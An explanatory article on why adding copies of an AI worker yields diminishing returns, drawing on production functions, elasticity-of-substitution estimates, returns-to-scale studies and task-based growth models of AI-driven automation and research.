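# Diminishing returns to duplicating AI workers

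## What a copied AI worker is, and how economists measure what it adds

An AI worker is a running instance of an AI model that does a job a person would otherwise do, such as answering customers or writing software. Because the model is software, its owner can start more instances as long as there is computing power to run them, and each instance counts as one copy. Diminishing returns set in when each additional copy adds less to output than the one before. Economists have long studied the same problem in farms, factories and research laboratories, and most of the tools for analysing AI workers come from that work.

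Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis from a research group that tracks AI progress, sets out the core argument for explosive economic growth. Chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow, so if AI can fully substitute for people, the workforce and with it the economy could grow many times faster than today. The argument works only if the extra workers keep adding output.

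Suppose an insurance firm runs 1,000 copies of an AI worker, each able to settle 50 claims a day, so the firm settles 50,000. If it adds 1,000 more copies, output doubles as long as customers file at least 100,000 claims a day and nothing else limits output. If customers file only 60,000, the second thousand copies add only 10,000 settled claims a day. If the first thousand had instead searched for a flaw in the firm's pricing formula and found it, a second thousand running the same search would add nothing, because they would find the same flaw.

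### What the firm copies and what it cannot copy

A model's skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Much of what a skilled person knows is harder to pass on. A senior lawyer, for example, may have a sound instinct for difficult cases but be unable to explain it to a junior. The economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that models also have know-how that is hard to put into words, but copying the weights transfers it to another machine. The firm can also copy a model's context, meaning the instructions, documents and record of earlier work in front of it. Trammell (2026) adds in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies can share code and experiment logs without the years of education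 that human colleagues need.

The podcaster Dwarkesh makes the strongest case for copying on these grounds in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He argues that Google could have a million software engineers as good as its very best, with the same judgment, and could copy whole teams that had proved to work well together. The essay concerns future systems that can do basically anything a human can, and he is only 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

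According to the same essay, each additional copy costs pennies, which is true of copying the file but not of running it. Each copy needs its own share of chips for as long as it works, so Dwarkesh names computing power as the limiting factor.

Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI had in 2025. The company's GPT-5 model produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure the model's output matched that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent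 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times, so a given amount of computing power supported more agents than before. All of these figures are headcounts, which measure an input and not how much more a firm produces when its headcount rises.

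How much an extra copy adds depends on the inputs that copying doesn't increase. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it afterwards. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he also compares the situation to that of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Data can also run short, as claims did for the insurance firm. Dwarkesh argues that General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. Time can be a limit too, since cells and laboratory animals grow at their own speed however many researchers are waiting, and laws and habits change slowly.

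### Marginal product and returns to scale

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for the most output that each combination of inputs can produce. Its usual form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. Here, each AI copy and the chips it runs on count together as labour, and K is whatever else the copies work with.

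The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of labour while the other inputs stay the same. It can differ greatly from the average output per worker. With 60,000 claims a day to settle, the insurance firm's 2,000 copies average 30 claims each. Copies 1,001 to 1,200 add 50 claims each, but the remaining 800 add none, and a manager who looked only at the average would keep paying for them.

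In most workplaces the decline is more gradual. Oregon State University's *Firms and Their Production Decisions*, a textbook chapter, describes a firm that adds workers to a single assembly line for tablet computers. The first worker assembles 6 tablets. The second adds 14 and the third 24, because the workers can specialise. After that the gains shrink. The fifth worker adds 10 and the eighth 4, and the ninth gets in the others' way so much that the total falls by 2. This illustrates the law of diminishing marginal returns, under which the marginal product of an input will eventually fall if a firm adds more of that input alone, though it may rise at first.

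A related measure, the output elasticity, is the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in one input. It equals the input's marginal product divided by its average product. With an elasticity of 1, one per cent more workers raise output by one per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.2 they raise it by only 0.2 per cent.

Returns to scale, by contrast, describe how output responds when a firm multiplies every input by the same factor. They are constant if doubling every input doubles output, increasing if output more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. A factory can have diminishing returns to labour and increasing returns to scale at the same time, as a second example from Oregon State University shows. With one unit of capital, one to five units of labour produce 100, 180, 250, 300 and 340 units of output, so each additional unit of labour adds less than the one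 before. But two units of labour with two units of capital produce 300, three times the output of one unit of each, so returns to scale are increasing over that range.

Arguments about AI workers often confuse these two ideas. A sceptic who points to the crowded assembly line is talking about adding labour alone, while an optimist who replies that the firm can build a second line is talking about increasing all inputs together. Both can be right about the same firm. They disagree about which inputs will grow along with the copies, and how soon. Economists define the short run as any period in which at least one input cannot change. The tablet maker needs three months to install a second line, so its short run lasts three months. Amodei expects something similar of AI on a larger scale, with other inputs limiting it heavily at first and AI finding ways around many of those limits over time,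 though never around physical laws.

### How easily copies can replace other inputs

To say how fast the marginal product falls, one needs a particular formula. The most familiar is the Cobb-Douglas function, which takes its name from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

Y = A · K^(1−α) · L^α

Here A is technology, the know-how that lets the same inputs yield more, and α is the output elasticity of labour. Suppose α is 0.6. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, while doubling both inputs multiplies it by 2, since the two exponents add to 1. The elasticity stays at 0.6 however many workers there are, so the marginal product is always 60 per cent of the average product, and both keep falling as workers are added. Output has no ceiling, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of capital.

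That last property is a strong assumption, and many kinds of work violate it. In a metal-stamping shop where each machine needs exactly one operator and makes 100 panels a day, eight machines and ten operators make 800 panels a day. The two extra operators add nothing, and hiring more would not raise output unless the shop also added machines.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function, covers both cases and everything between them. As *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts, Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use it to study AI. Without its technology terms, and with a weight of 0.6 on labour, it reads:

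Y = (0.4 · K^ρ + 0.6 · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that goes with a one per cent change in the ratio of their marginal products. At σ = 0 the function describes the stamping shop, and at σ = 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. The inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer one limits output, and gross substitutes when σ is above 1. The economists Growiec and Muck call this difference crucial for long-run growth. Trammell and Korinek put σ for capital and human labour today at no more than 1.

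A hypothetical firm starts with one unit of capital and one of labour, which together produce one unit of output at any σ. It then multiplies its labour while keeping its capital the same.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Marginal product of labour at 10 times, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 40% |
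| 2 | 5.3 | 41.0 | 73% |

In the first row, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and output with ten times the labour is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. More labour shrinks the 0.06 towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.4, which is 2.5. A hundredfold increase in workers brings output close to that limit, and further copies add almost nothing. In the bottom row, where substitution is easy, output has no such limit, but the marginal product still falls by about a quarter.

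σ may hardly matter for a firm that goes from 1,000 copies to 2,000. If a firm starts with one unit each of labour and capital, doubling its labour raises output by 43 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 56 per cent at σ = 2, a difference few firms could detect in their accounts. If it starts with ten units of labour to one of capital, the same doubling raises output by 7 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 80 per cent at σ = 2. Experience with modest numbers of AI workers is therefore a poor guide to what very large numbers would do.

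### Rival goods and nonrival ideas

In the examples so far, the copies make things or settle claims, but they can also look for better ways to do that work. Chatterji and colleagues allow for both when they write a firm's output as Y = A(I) · F(K, L, I), where machine intelligence, I, is an ordinary input to production and may also raise technology, A. Duplication affects the two kinds of work differently.

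The reason is a distinction that the economist Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory. Most goods, such as a machine, a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time, are rival, which means that one person's use of them prevents another's (Jones 2019, *Paul Romer*). Ideas are nonrival. The recipe for oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of salts, sugar and water that saves children with diarrhoea, does not become scarcer as more parents use it. An AI worker's weights are nonrival, like a recipe, but each running copy is rival because it occupies chips that nothing else can use in the meantime.

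A simple argument suggests that production has constant returns to scale in rival inputs. A firm that wants to make twice as many computers can build an identical factory across the street, with identical workers and materials, and use the design it already has. If F is output, A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs together, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If ideas also improve, output more than doubles. Any single input can still have diminishing returns. Jones notes that Solow's growth model has constant returns to all rival inputs together but diminishing returns to capital alone, which is why accumulating capital cannot sustain growth in that model.

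A second identical factory doubles output, but the argument fails for research because two teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Trammell observes that two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can do different useful work at the same time. Growth models represent this loss with a single number, the duplication exponent λ. Ideas are also nonrival, so a single idea can improve the work of every copy at once, provided it is new.

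A further copy can add less than the one before it for any of these reasons:

- Complementary inputs run short: there are more copies than the machines, data, experiments or customers can keep busy.
- Several copies make the same discovery, and only the first has any value.
- Coordination uses up time and computing power, because someone or something has to divide the work, pass results around and merge the pieces.
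- Copies share errors. Identical weights bring identical blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.
- Some steps have to wait for others, as when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, and extra copies cannot start early.

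## Why doubling every input should double output, and what firm data show

According to what economists call the replication argument, a firm can double its output by building and staffing a second identical factory. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but reuses the same design. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories together would have produced three times the original storage capacity.

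A second factory that is identical to the first, and runs independently under the same conditions, must make just as much. A firm with twice the inputs can therefore make at least twice as much. It may make more if it finds a better use for the inputs than running two separate factories. For instance, one large furnace may lose less heat than two small ones.

So the argument shows that doubling all the rival inputs at least doubles output. It establishes exactly constant returns only if half the inputs can also make at least half the output. In symbols, where A stands for ideas and X for all the rival inputs, F(A, 2X) ≥ 2F(A, X) and F(A, X) ≥ ½F(A, 2X) together imply F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If nobody can build half a factory, the second inequality may fail, and returns to scale may then be increasing.

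### What the firm has to copy

The list of inputs in X has to be complete, and Romer includes human skills in it. A person who can add cannot work in two places at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI worker's skills are copied along with its weights, so a firm that replicates an AI-run operation has fewer inputs to double, though it still has to double the chips and everything else the copies use.

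In some trades, customers are also an input that has to double. The insurance firm's second thousand copies added little because the firm doubled its workers and chips but not its claims. A disk-drive maker can build the second factory without new customers, but it may then have to cut its price to sell the extra drives. The replication argument covers only the quantity it makes.

Some inputs are impossible to double. A wine grower can buy more barrels but not more of one particular hillside. Romer replies that this doesn't affect the production function, which describes what would happen if the grower had a second hillside. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the claim that doubling every input doubles output hard to refute, because whenever a second plant does worse than the first, a defender can name some input that the firm failed to copy. For estimating how far production can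 expand, it is more important to know how much the missing input contributes.

Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of the economy below 5 per cent. If land enters a Cobb-Douglas function with an elasticity of 0.05, doubling everything else multiplies output by 2^0.95, or 1.93. A thousandfold increase in everything else multiplies output by about 700. The loss is small because Cobb-Douglas lets other inputs substitute for land. If land is instead a gross complement, it eventually stops output from growing, however small its share is today.

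Another difficulty is that some equipment comes only in large units. Romer sets this aside because he is concerned with whole economies. A firm that needs 1.5 factories has to build two and leave a quarter of its capacity idle, but a firm that needs 100.5 builds 101 and leaves only about 0.5% idle. The objection therefore matters less as operations grow.

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, attributes differences in firm size to differences in managerial talent, with more talented managers running larger firms. In his model, a firm consists of one manager and the labour and capital under her control. Its output is x · g(f(n, k)), where x is her talent, n is labour and k is capital. The inner function f has constant returns to scale, but g rises ever more slowly because she has to spread her attention over a larger operation, which limits her span of control. If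 g is a power function with an exponent of 0.8, doubling the workers and machines under the same manager multiplies output by only 1.74.

A defender of replication can answer that the firm hasn't doubled every input until it hires a second manager. But managers in Lucas's model differ in talent, so a firm that already has the best one can only hire a worse one.

### Estimates for industries and firms

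Jones offers constant returns only as a useful benchmark, so how close real industries come to it is a matter of measurement. The usual method compares the growth of an industry's output with the growth of its inputs. Economists combine the growth of labour, capital and materials into one index, weighting each by its share of costs, and estimate γ in the equation

growth of output = γ · growth of inputs + growth of technology

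If γ is 1, returns to scale are constant. If it is 1.05, ten per cent more of every input brings 10.5 per cent more output.

The economist Robert Hall concluded in 1990 that American manufacturing had increasing returns. Basu and Fernald (1993), in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing*, applied his method to 21 industries from 1959 to 1984. They estimated a γ of 1.17 with Hall's data, but 1.02 or 1.03 with data they considered sounder. They read the lower estimates as essentially constant returns.

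About two thirds of the difference came from Hall's use of value added, which is output minus the cost of materials. When a firm charges more than its marginal cost, an extra unit of materials adds more to the value of its output than the firm pays for that unit. Subtracting only the payment leaves part of the materials' contribution in value added, where it looks like the contribution of labour and capital. The remaining third came from the quality of inputs. A factory that replaces novices with experienced workers can produce more in the same number of hours, and the extra output looks like a gain from scale unless the economist adjusts for experience.

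Productivity differences that economists cannot observe also distort the results. When a firm discovers a better process, it tends to hire more people, so output and employment rise together for reasons unrelated to scale. According to *Production Functions and Productivity*, a textbook chapter, this usually makes the estimated elasticity of labour too high and that of capital too low. Estimates of the value of extra workers based on such regressions therefore tend to be too high. Basu and Fernald tried to avoid the problem by using only the changes in inputs that were correlated with oil prices, defence spending and the president's party. Two years later they doubted that this method worked for large groups of industries, because the same events also shift production from one industry to another.

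In that later working paper, Basu and Fernald (1995) estimated γ separately for each industry from 1959 to 1989 and averaged the results. Without the remedy, the average was 0.83 for the private economy and 0.93 for manufacturing. Within manufacturing, it was 1.07 for durable goods and 0.77 for non-durables.

A γ of 0.77 is hard to believe for an individual firm, which could do better by running separate copies of its plant. The firm would also have to sell below marginal cost, because γ equals the ratio of price to marginal cost, multiplied by one minus the share of profit in revenue. If profits were 3 per cent of revenue, the price would be about a fifth below marginal cost. Basu and Fernald attribute the low estimate to combining unlike producers. If the inputs added in a boom go mainly to less productive firms, an industry's output grows proportionally less than its inputs, even if every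 firm has constant returns. In the published version, *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (1997), they conclude that returns in a typical American industry are approximately constant.

Ahmad, Fernald and Khan (2019), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux*, repeated the exercise for the following three decades with two datasets and found constant or slightly decreasing returns. They also estimated that prices exceed marginal cost by about 12 per cent, while other recent studies had put this markup at 15 to 40 per cent. By the same identity, a 12 per cent markup under constant returns corresponds to profits of about 11 per cent of revenue. With profits at that level, a 40 per cent markup would require a γ of 1.25, well above the estimates from the industry data.

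Estimates from firm data have a similar average but vary more. Basu and Fernald cite an older study by Griliches and Ringstad, which typically puts returns to scale for firms between 1.03 and 1.05. *Returns to Scale* (2024), a Bundesbank discussion paper based on administrative records, finds increasing returns mostly in manufacturing. *Scalable vs. Productive Technologies* (Chan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses Canadian and American records and finds higher returns to scale in larger firms, even within the same industry. The whole difference came from intermediate inputs, such as parts and materials, and not from a higher elasticity of labour.

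Firm data have their own weakness, which Gorodnichenko describes in *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale*. Accounts record revenue and costs well but seldom record prices and quantities. Suppose a bakery doubles all its inputs, bakes twice as many loaves and has to cut its price by 10 per cent to sell them. Revenue rises by only 80 per cent, so an economist who treats revenue as output would estimate a γ of 0.85, even though the bakery's production has exactly constant returns.

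### Larger firms and research output

These estimates concern producing goods and services. In research, larger firms appear to get less for their money. Cohen and Klepper's *A Reprise of Size and R & D* (1996) builds on earlier findings that, within an industry, research spending rises roughly in proportion to firm size, but larger firms produce fewer patents and innovations per research dollar.

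Large firms get less output per research dollar, which looks like diminishing returns, but Cohen and Klepper attribute it to the projects firms choose. Suppose a project costs $2 million and will save one dollar on every unit sold. A firm that sells 10 million units a year will take it on, and a firm that sells one million may not. Both firms carry out the best projects, but the large one also takes on some weaker ones that pay only because it sells so much. This lowers its average output per research dollar, even if it would do as well as the small firm on any given project.

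In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (2018), Akcigit and Kerr matched American census records with patents and distinguished internal research, which firms do to improve their existing products, from external research, which they do to enter new lines of business. External research increased slightly less than proportionally with firm size.

Selection makes all such comparisons hard to interpret. A start-up that fails before it patents anything may not appear in the data, while a failed project at a large company still counts in that company's research budget. Large firms also tend to make more kinds of products, so comparing firms by size partly means comparing firms with different product ranges. Jovanovic (1993) notes that managerial know-how can serve several products at once, and links diversification to research spending. We can't infer from any of this evidence what would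 happen if a particular laboratory doubled its staff.

### When the firm can copy the manager

In Lucas's model, the second manager is worse than the first because talent is scarce, but if the manager is an AI model, the second can be identical. Suppose every manager supervises ten subordinates. A firm with 1,000 workers then needs 111 managers: 100 to supervise the workers, ten to supervise those managers and one at the top. A firm with a million workers needs 111,111, so both firms have about 11 managers per 100 workers. Management need not become scarcer as the firm grows, though an instruction in the larger firm passes through six layers of managers instead of three and may lose information at each.

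Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, build such losses into an example. In a firm of m workers, each produces

L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

Here L is the workers' competence, and the middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term depends on c, their ability to coordinate, and shrinks as the firm grows whenever c is below 1. For a group of human programmers with L at 1.8 and c at 0.75, output per person peaks at 5.0 units in a firm of six. Twelve programmers produce 59.5 units in two firms of six but only 57.2 in a single firm. In a firm of 100, each would produce 3.2 units. The best way to use more programmers is therefore to set up more firms of six, as in the replication argument.

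Greater competence raises output at every size but leaves the best size at six. Better coordination increases the best size, and once c passes 1, output per worker keeps rising and one large firm outperforms any number of small ones. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI copies might cross that threshold because they share the same weights, can hand over their complete working state and can pursue a common objective. But the researchers treat this as an open empirical question and describe current AI models as still fairly poor at coordinating.

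Human managers may keep part of the job for some time. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models managers whose AI tools take over routine supervision but leave them certain consequential decisions. If each worker takes up 10 per cent of a manager's time, the manager can supervise ten workers. If the tools can cut this to 2 per cent but no further, the number rises towards a limit of 50. Without that minimum, it would rise indefinitely. Farach assumes the minimum and does not measure it. The minimum limits only how many workers one manager can supervise, so a firm that can copy managers who make those decisions well can still grow by adding more of them.

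The span may even narrow again. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents another theoretical model, in which better AI can lead a firm to employ less knowledgeable workers. These workers refer more problems to experts, so each expert can oversee fewer workers.

The evidence so far fits a partial relaxation of the limit. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. Yet in a Gartner survey reported by Fortune (2026), 75 per cent of human resources leaders said their managers were already overwhelmed by expanding responsibilities.

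Cheaper coordination need not make firms larger, because it can also make buying from outsiders easier. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) compares two ways of connecting suppliers of AI services. If each supplier connects directly to every other, 100 suppliers need 4,950 links, but if all use one shared standard, they need only 100. Klein and Wieczorek, who run a company that sells such infrastructure, expect many small specialists to take over work from large firms in fast-changing fields. Their prediction depends on the cost of checking a task growing more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. The replication argument applies whether the copied operations belong to one firm or to a hundred, as long as each operation has everything it needs.

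### Copying an operation and adding workers to it

The industry estimates near 1 come from regressions that treat labour, capital and materials as a single index, so they measure how output changes when all three grow together. A γ of 1 does not show how much of the total is due to labour. Even with γ at 1, doubling the workers alone could raise output by 23 per cent, if labour's output elasticity is 0.3, or by less than 4 per cent, if it is 0.05.

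The estimates also come from industries run by people, where inputs change gradually from year to year. Only the replication argument covers a thousandfold expansion, and it requires a thousand complete operations. Even a second operation at the insurance firm would need another 1,000 copies, the chips to run them and another 50,000 claims a day.

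## When copies multiply but machines, materials and human tasks do not

A firm that cannot build a complete second operation can still add copies to the one it has. How much it gains depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. With a weight of a on capital and 1 − a on labour, the earlier CES function becomes:

Y = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and the second term disappears. Only a · K^ρ remains inside the brackets. Raising it to the power 1/ρ gives the level that output approaches as labour grows without limit:

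ceiling = a^(1/ρ) · K = a^(σ/(σ−1)) · K

When a is 0.4 and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so output cannot exceed 2.5 times its starting level, as in the earlier example.

Output has a ceiling because each unit of it needs a minimum amount of capital. The firm in the example starts with one unit of capital per unit of output. Extra workers can lower that figure, for instance by running the machines all night or wasting less material, but not below 0.4. One unit of capital therefore cannot yield more than 2.5 units of output.

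At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, because adding enough labour can bring the capital needed per unit of output as close to zero as the firm likes. When σ is above 1, labour can produce some output even without capital. At σ = 2, labour's marginal product never drops below 60 per cent of its starting value, however many copies the firm adds.

### Estimates of σ for capital and labour

Economists have estimated σ for human labour and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. Their results apply to AI workers only to the extent that copies do the same work as people.

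In a 2021 paper, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing as a whole was between 0.5 and 0.7. They used census records of individual factories to measure how much more capital per worker plants used where local wages were higher. They then added the effect of customers switching between plants. When wages rise, factories that rely less on labour can keep their prices down and win business from the others, so the industry as a whole shifts towards capital even if no factory changes its methods.

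Two teams have pooled estimates from earlier studies. Michael Knoblach and two co-authors combined 2,419 estimates for the United States and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Sebastian Gechert and three co-authors collected 3,186 estimates, which averaged 0.9, and concluded that this average was far too high, partly because of publication bias. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, so researchers who get one tend to discard it, while an estimate that is too high by the same margin looks plausible and gets published. After correcting for this bias and for methodological weaknesses, the team arrived at 0.3.

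Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman disagree, estimating σ at about 1.25. In 2014 they compared trends across countries and found that labour's share of income had fallen more where the price of machinery and other investment goods had fallen faster. That implies a σ above 1, because firms must have replaced enough workers with capital that spending on capital rose relative to wages even as capital got cheaper. Gechert's team found that studies based on differences between countries tend to produce higher elasticities, which may explain part of the gap.

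The following figures apply these estimates to a firm with a capital weight of 0.4 and a starting output of 1.

| Source of the estimate | σ | Ceiling on output | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and co-authors | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, low end | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, high end | 0.7 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Knoblach and co-authors, high end | 0.87 | 460 | 26 |
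| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.25 | none | 169 |

Most of the evidence suggests that output has a ceiling, but the height of that ceiling is very uncertain. Among the estimates below 1, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by between 1.5 and 26.

### Why a thousandfold increase is different

The table also assumes that σ stays constant over a range that nobody has observed. Wages in one American city might be a third higher than in another, not a thousand times higher. Capital per worker has also mostly risen over time, whereas mass copying of AI workers would reduce it.

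Suppose a workshop knows two techniques. The first needs one machine and one worker for each unit of output, and the second needs half a machine and three workers. Within either technique, workers can't replace machinery. With one machine and one worker, the workshop makes one unit. With one machine and six workers, it switches to the second technique and makes two. A seventh worker adds nothing unless somebody invents a technique that needs less machinery per unit, and nobody had much reason to look for one while workers were scarce.

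An estimate of σ from past data can therefore be too low for the long run. It reflects only the techniques that were worth inventing at the time, and existing equipment, which firms take decades to replace, fixes how many people a factory needs. But assuming a constant σ can also be too optimistic, because a smelter, for example, can't make aluminium without ore and electricity, however the work is organised.

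Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give another reason for σ to be higher in the long run. When wages rise, firms shift tasks from people to machines. Estimates of σ for capital and labour partly capture this switching, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. They therefore use 0.3 as their main value for it.

### From two inputs to many tasks

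A model with only capital and labour treats everything people do as a single input, but AI may take over some tasks years before others. Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks. Firms can use either people or machines for each task, and they choose whichever costs less. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those with the lowest output, called weak links, limit total output. In this model AI counts as a machine, and labour means only people.

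An unlimited supply of copies then means unlimited output on the tasks that AI can do. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the same ceiling as before, with 1 − s in place of a. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does every task a person could do remotely on a computer, and they put those tasks at a third of GDP. Unlimited output on all of them would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3. A version of the paper from ten weeks earlier used σ = 0.5, which gave a gain of 50 per cent. At σ = 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

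The 19 per cent gain at σ = 0.3 assumes that nothing else changes, but the people who used to do the computer work would be free to do something else. Suppose they make up half the workforce and all move to the remaining human tasks, where they do as well as the people already there. The gain then more than doubles, to 48 per cent, though that is still small for an infinite supply of AI workers.

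As evidence for a low σ, Jones and Tonetti cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect the share to fall if computers and other inputs are complements. The fall is more striking because computers took over additional tasks in the same period. However, the figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the later boom in AI data centres.

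Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are less secure. They had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. It estimated that machines did a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Combining this with productivity statistics, they conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation proceeded at half the speed the tool reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

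For the future they add research, which uses up part of output and makes machines better, so that automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They run the model at two speeds:

- If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at constant growth.
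- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. But the speed of automation matters at least as much. Even if tasks are strong complements, growth could be very fast if AI learns nearly all of them quickly. In the slower scenario, machines at first take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the faster one about 4 per cent. At a constant 4 per cent, they would need 17 years to take over half of what people still do. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. His *Weak links and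 limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, and he expects at least 30 per cent by then.

### Bottlenecks in research

Research also consists of many tasks, from choosing a question to running the experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) combines these tasks with a CES function and asks how much progress a laboratory can buy with a fixed budget. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated, for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, how strongly a team's research output depends on its weaker members. The elasticity of substitution was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. Those estimates compare people with other people, so applying them to people and machines is an assumption.

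About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, buildings and materials. If all of these became infinitely productive while people kept doing their present tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25 at σ = 0.5. This is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first comes from the unlimited output of the machines, and the second from hiring more people with the money the laboratory no longer has to spend on machine tasks. The second factor assumes that more researchers are available at the same salary. If every laboratory tried to hire at once, they would mostly bid up salaries, and with a fixed number of researchers only the first factor would remain.

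Even a limit of 2.25 is too high, because no number of AI workers will make a telescope or a particle accelerator infinitely productive. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

The limits rise quickly once AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With unlimited AI output, progress speeds up fourfold if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, tenfold if it takes over slightly more than half, and 225-fold if it takes over 90 per cent. A laboratory that already has plenty of copies therefore gains far more from teaching them another task than from buying more copies. Benjamin Jones expects the effect to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

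A second bottleneck arises when the economy combines results from different fields. If software improves a thousandfold but construction barely improves, construction will hold back overall growth, just as one slow task holds back a research project.

Scientists' use of AI shows early signs of such bottlenecks. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, but many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from analysis towards physical experiments and checking.

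Additional hypotheses can be useful even if they lengthen the queue. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month may learn more by choosing the best ten of 200 ideas than the best ten of 20. But each added idea helps less as the pool grows, and the benefit depends on someone being able to tell which ideas are good. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions and does not measure how many discoveries they made.

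Checking takes people's time too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT and found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. If this rate stays the same as the number of copies grows, the copies will eventually produce more than the available scientists can review.

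### When the scarce input becomes valuable

The main reply to these arguments is that a scarce input becomes more valuable, which gives people a reason to make more of it or find a replacement. In the CES example with σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour makes the marginal product of capital about six times as high. An investor who earned 10 per cent a year on a machine could then earn about 60 per cent.

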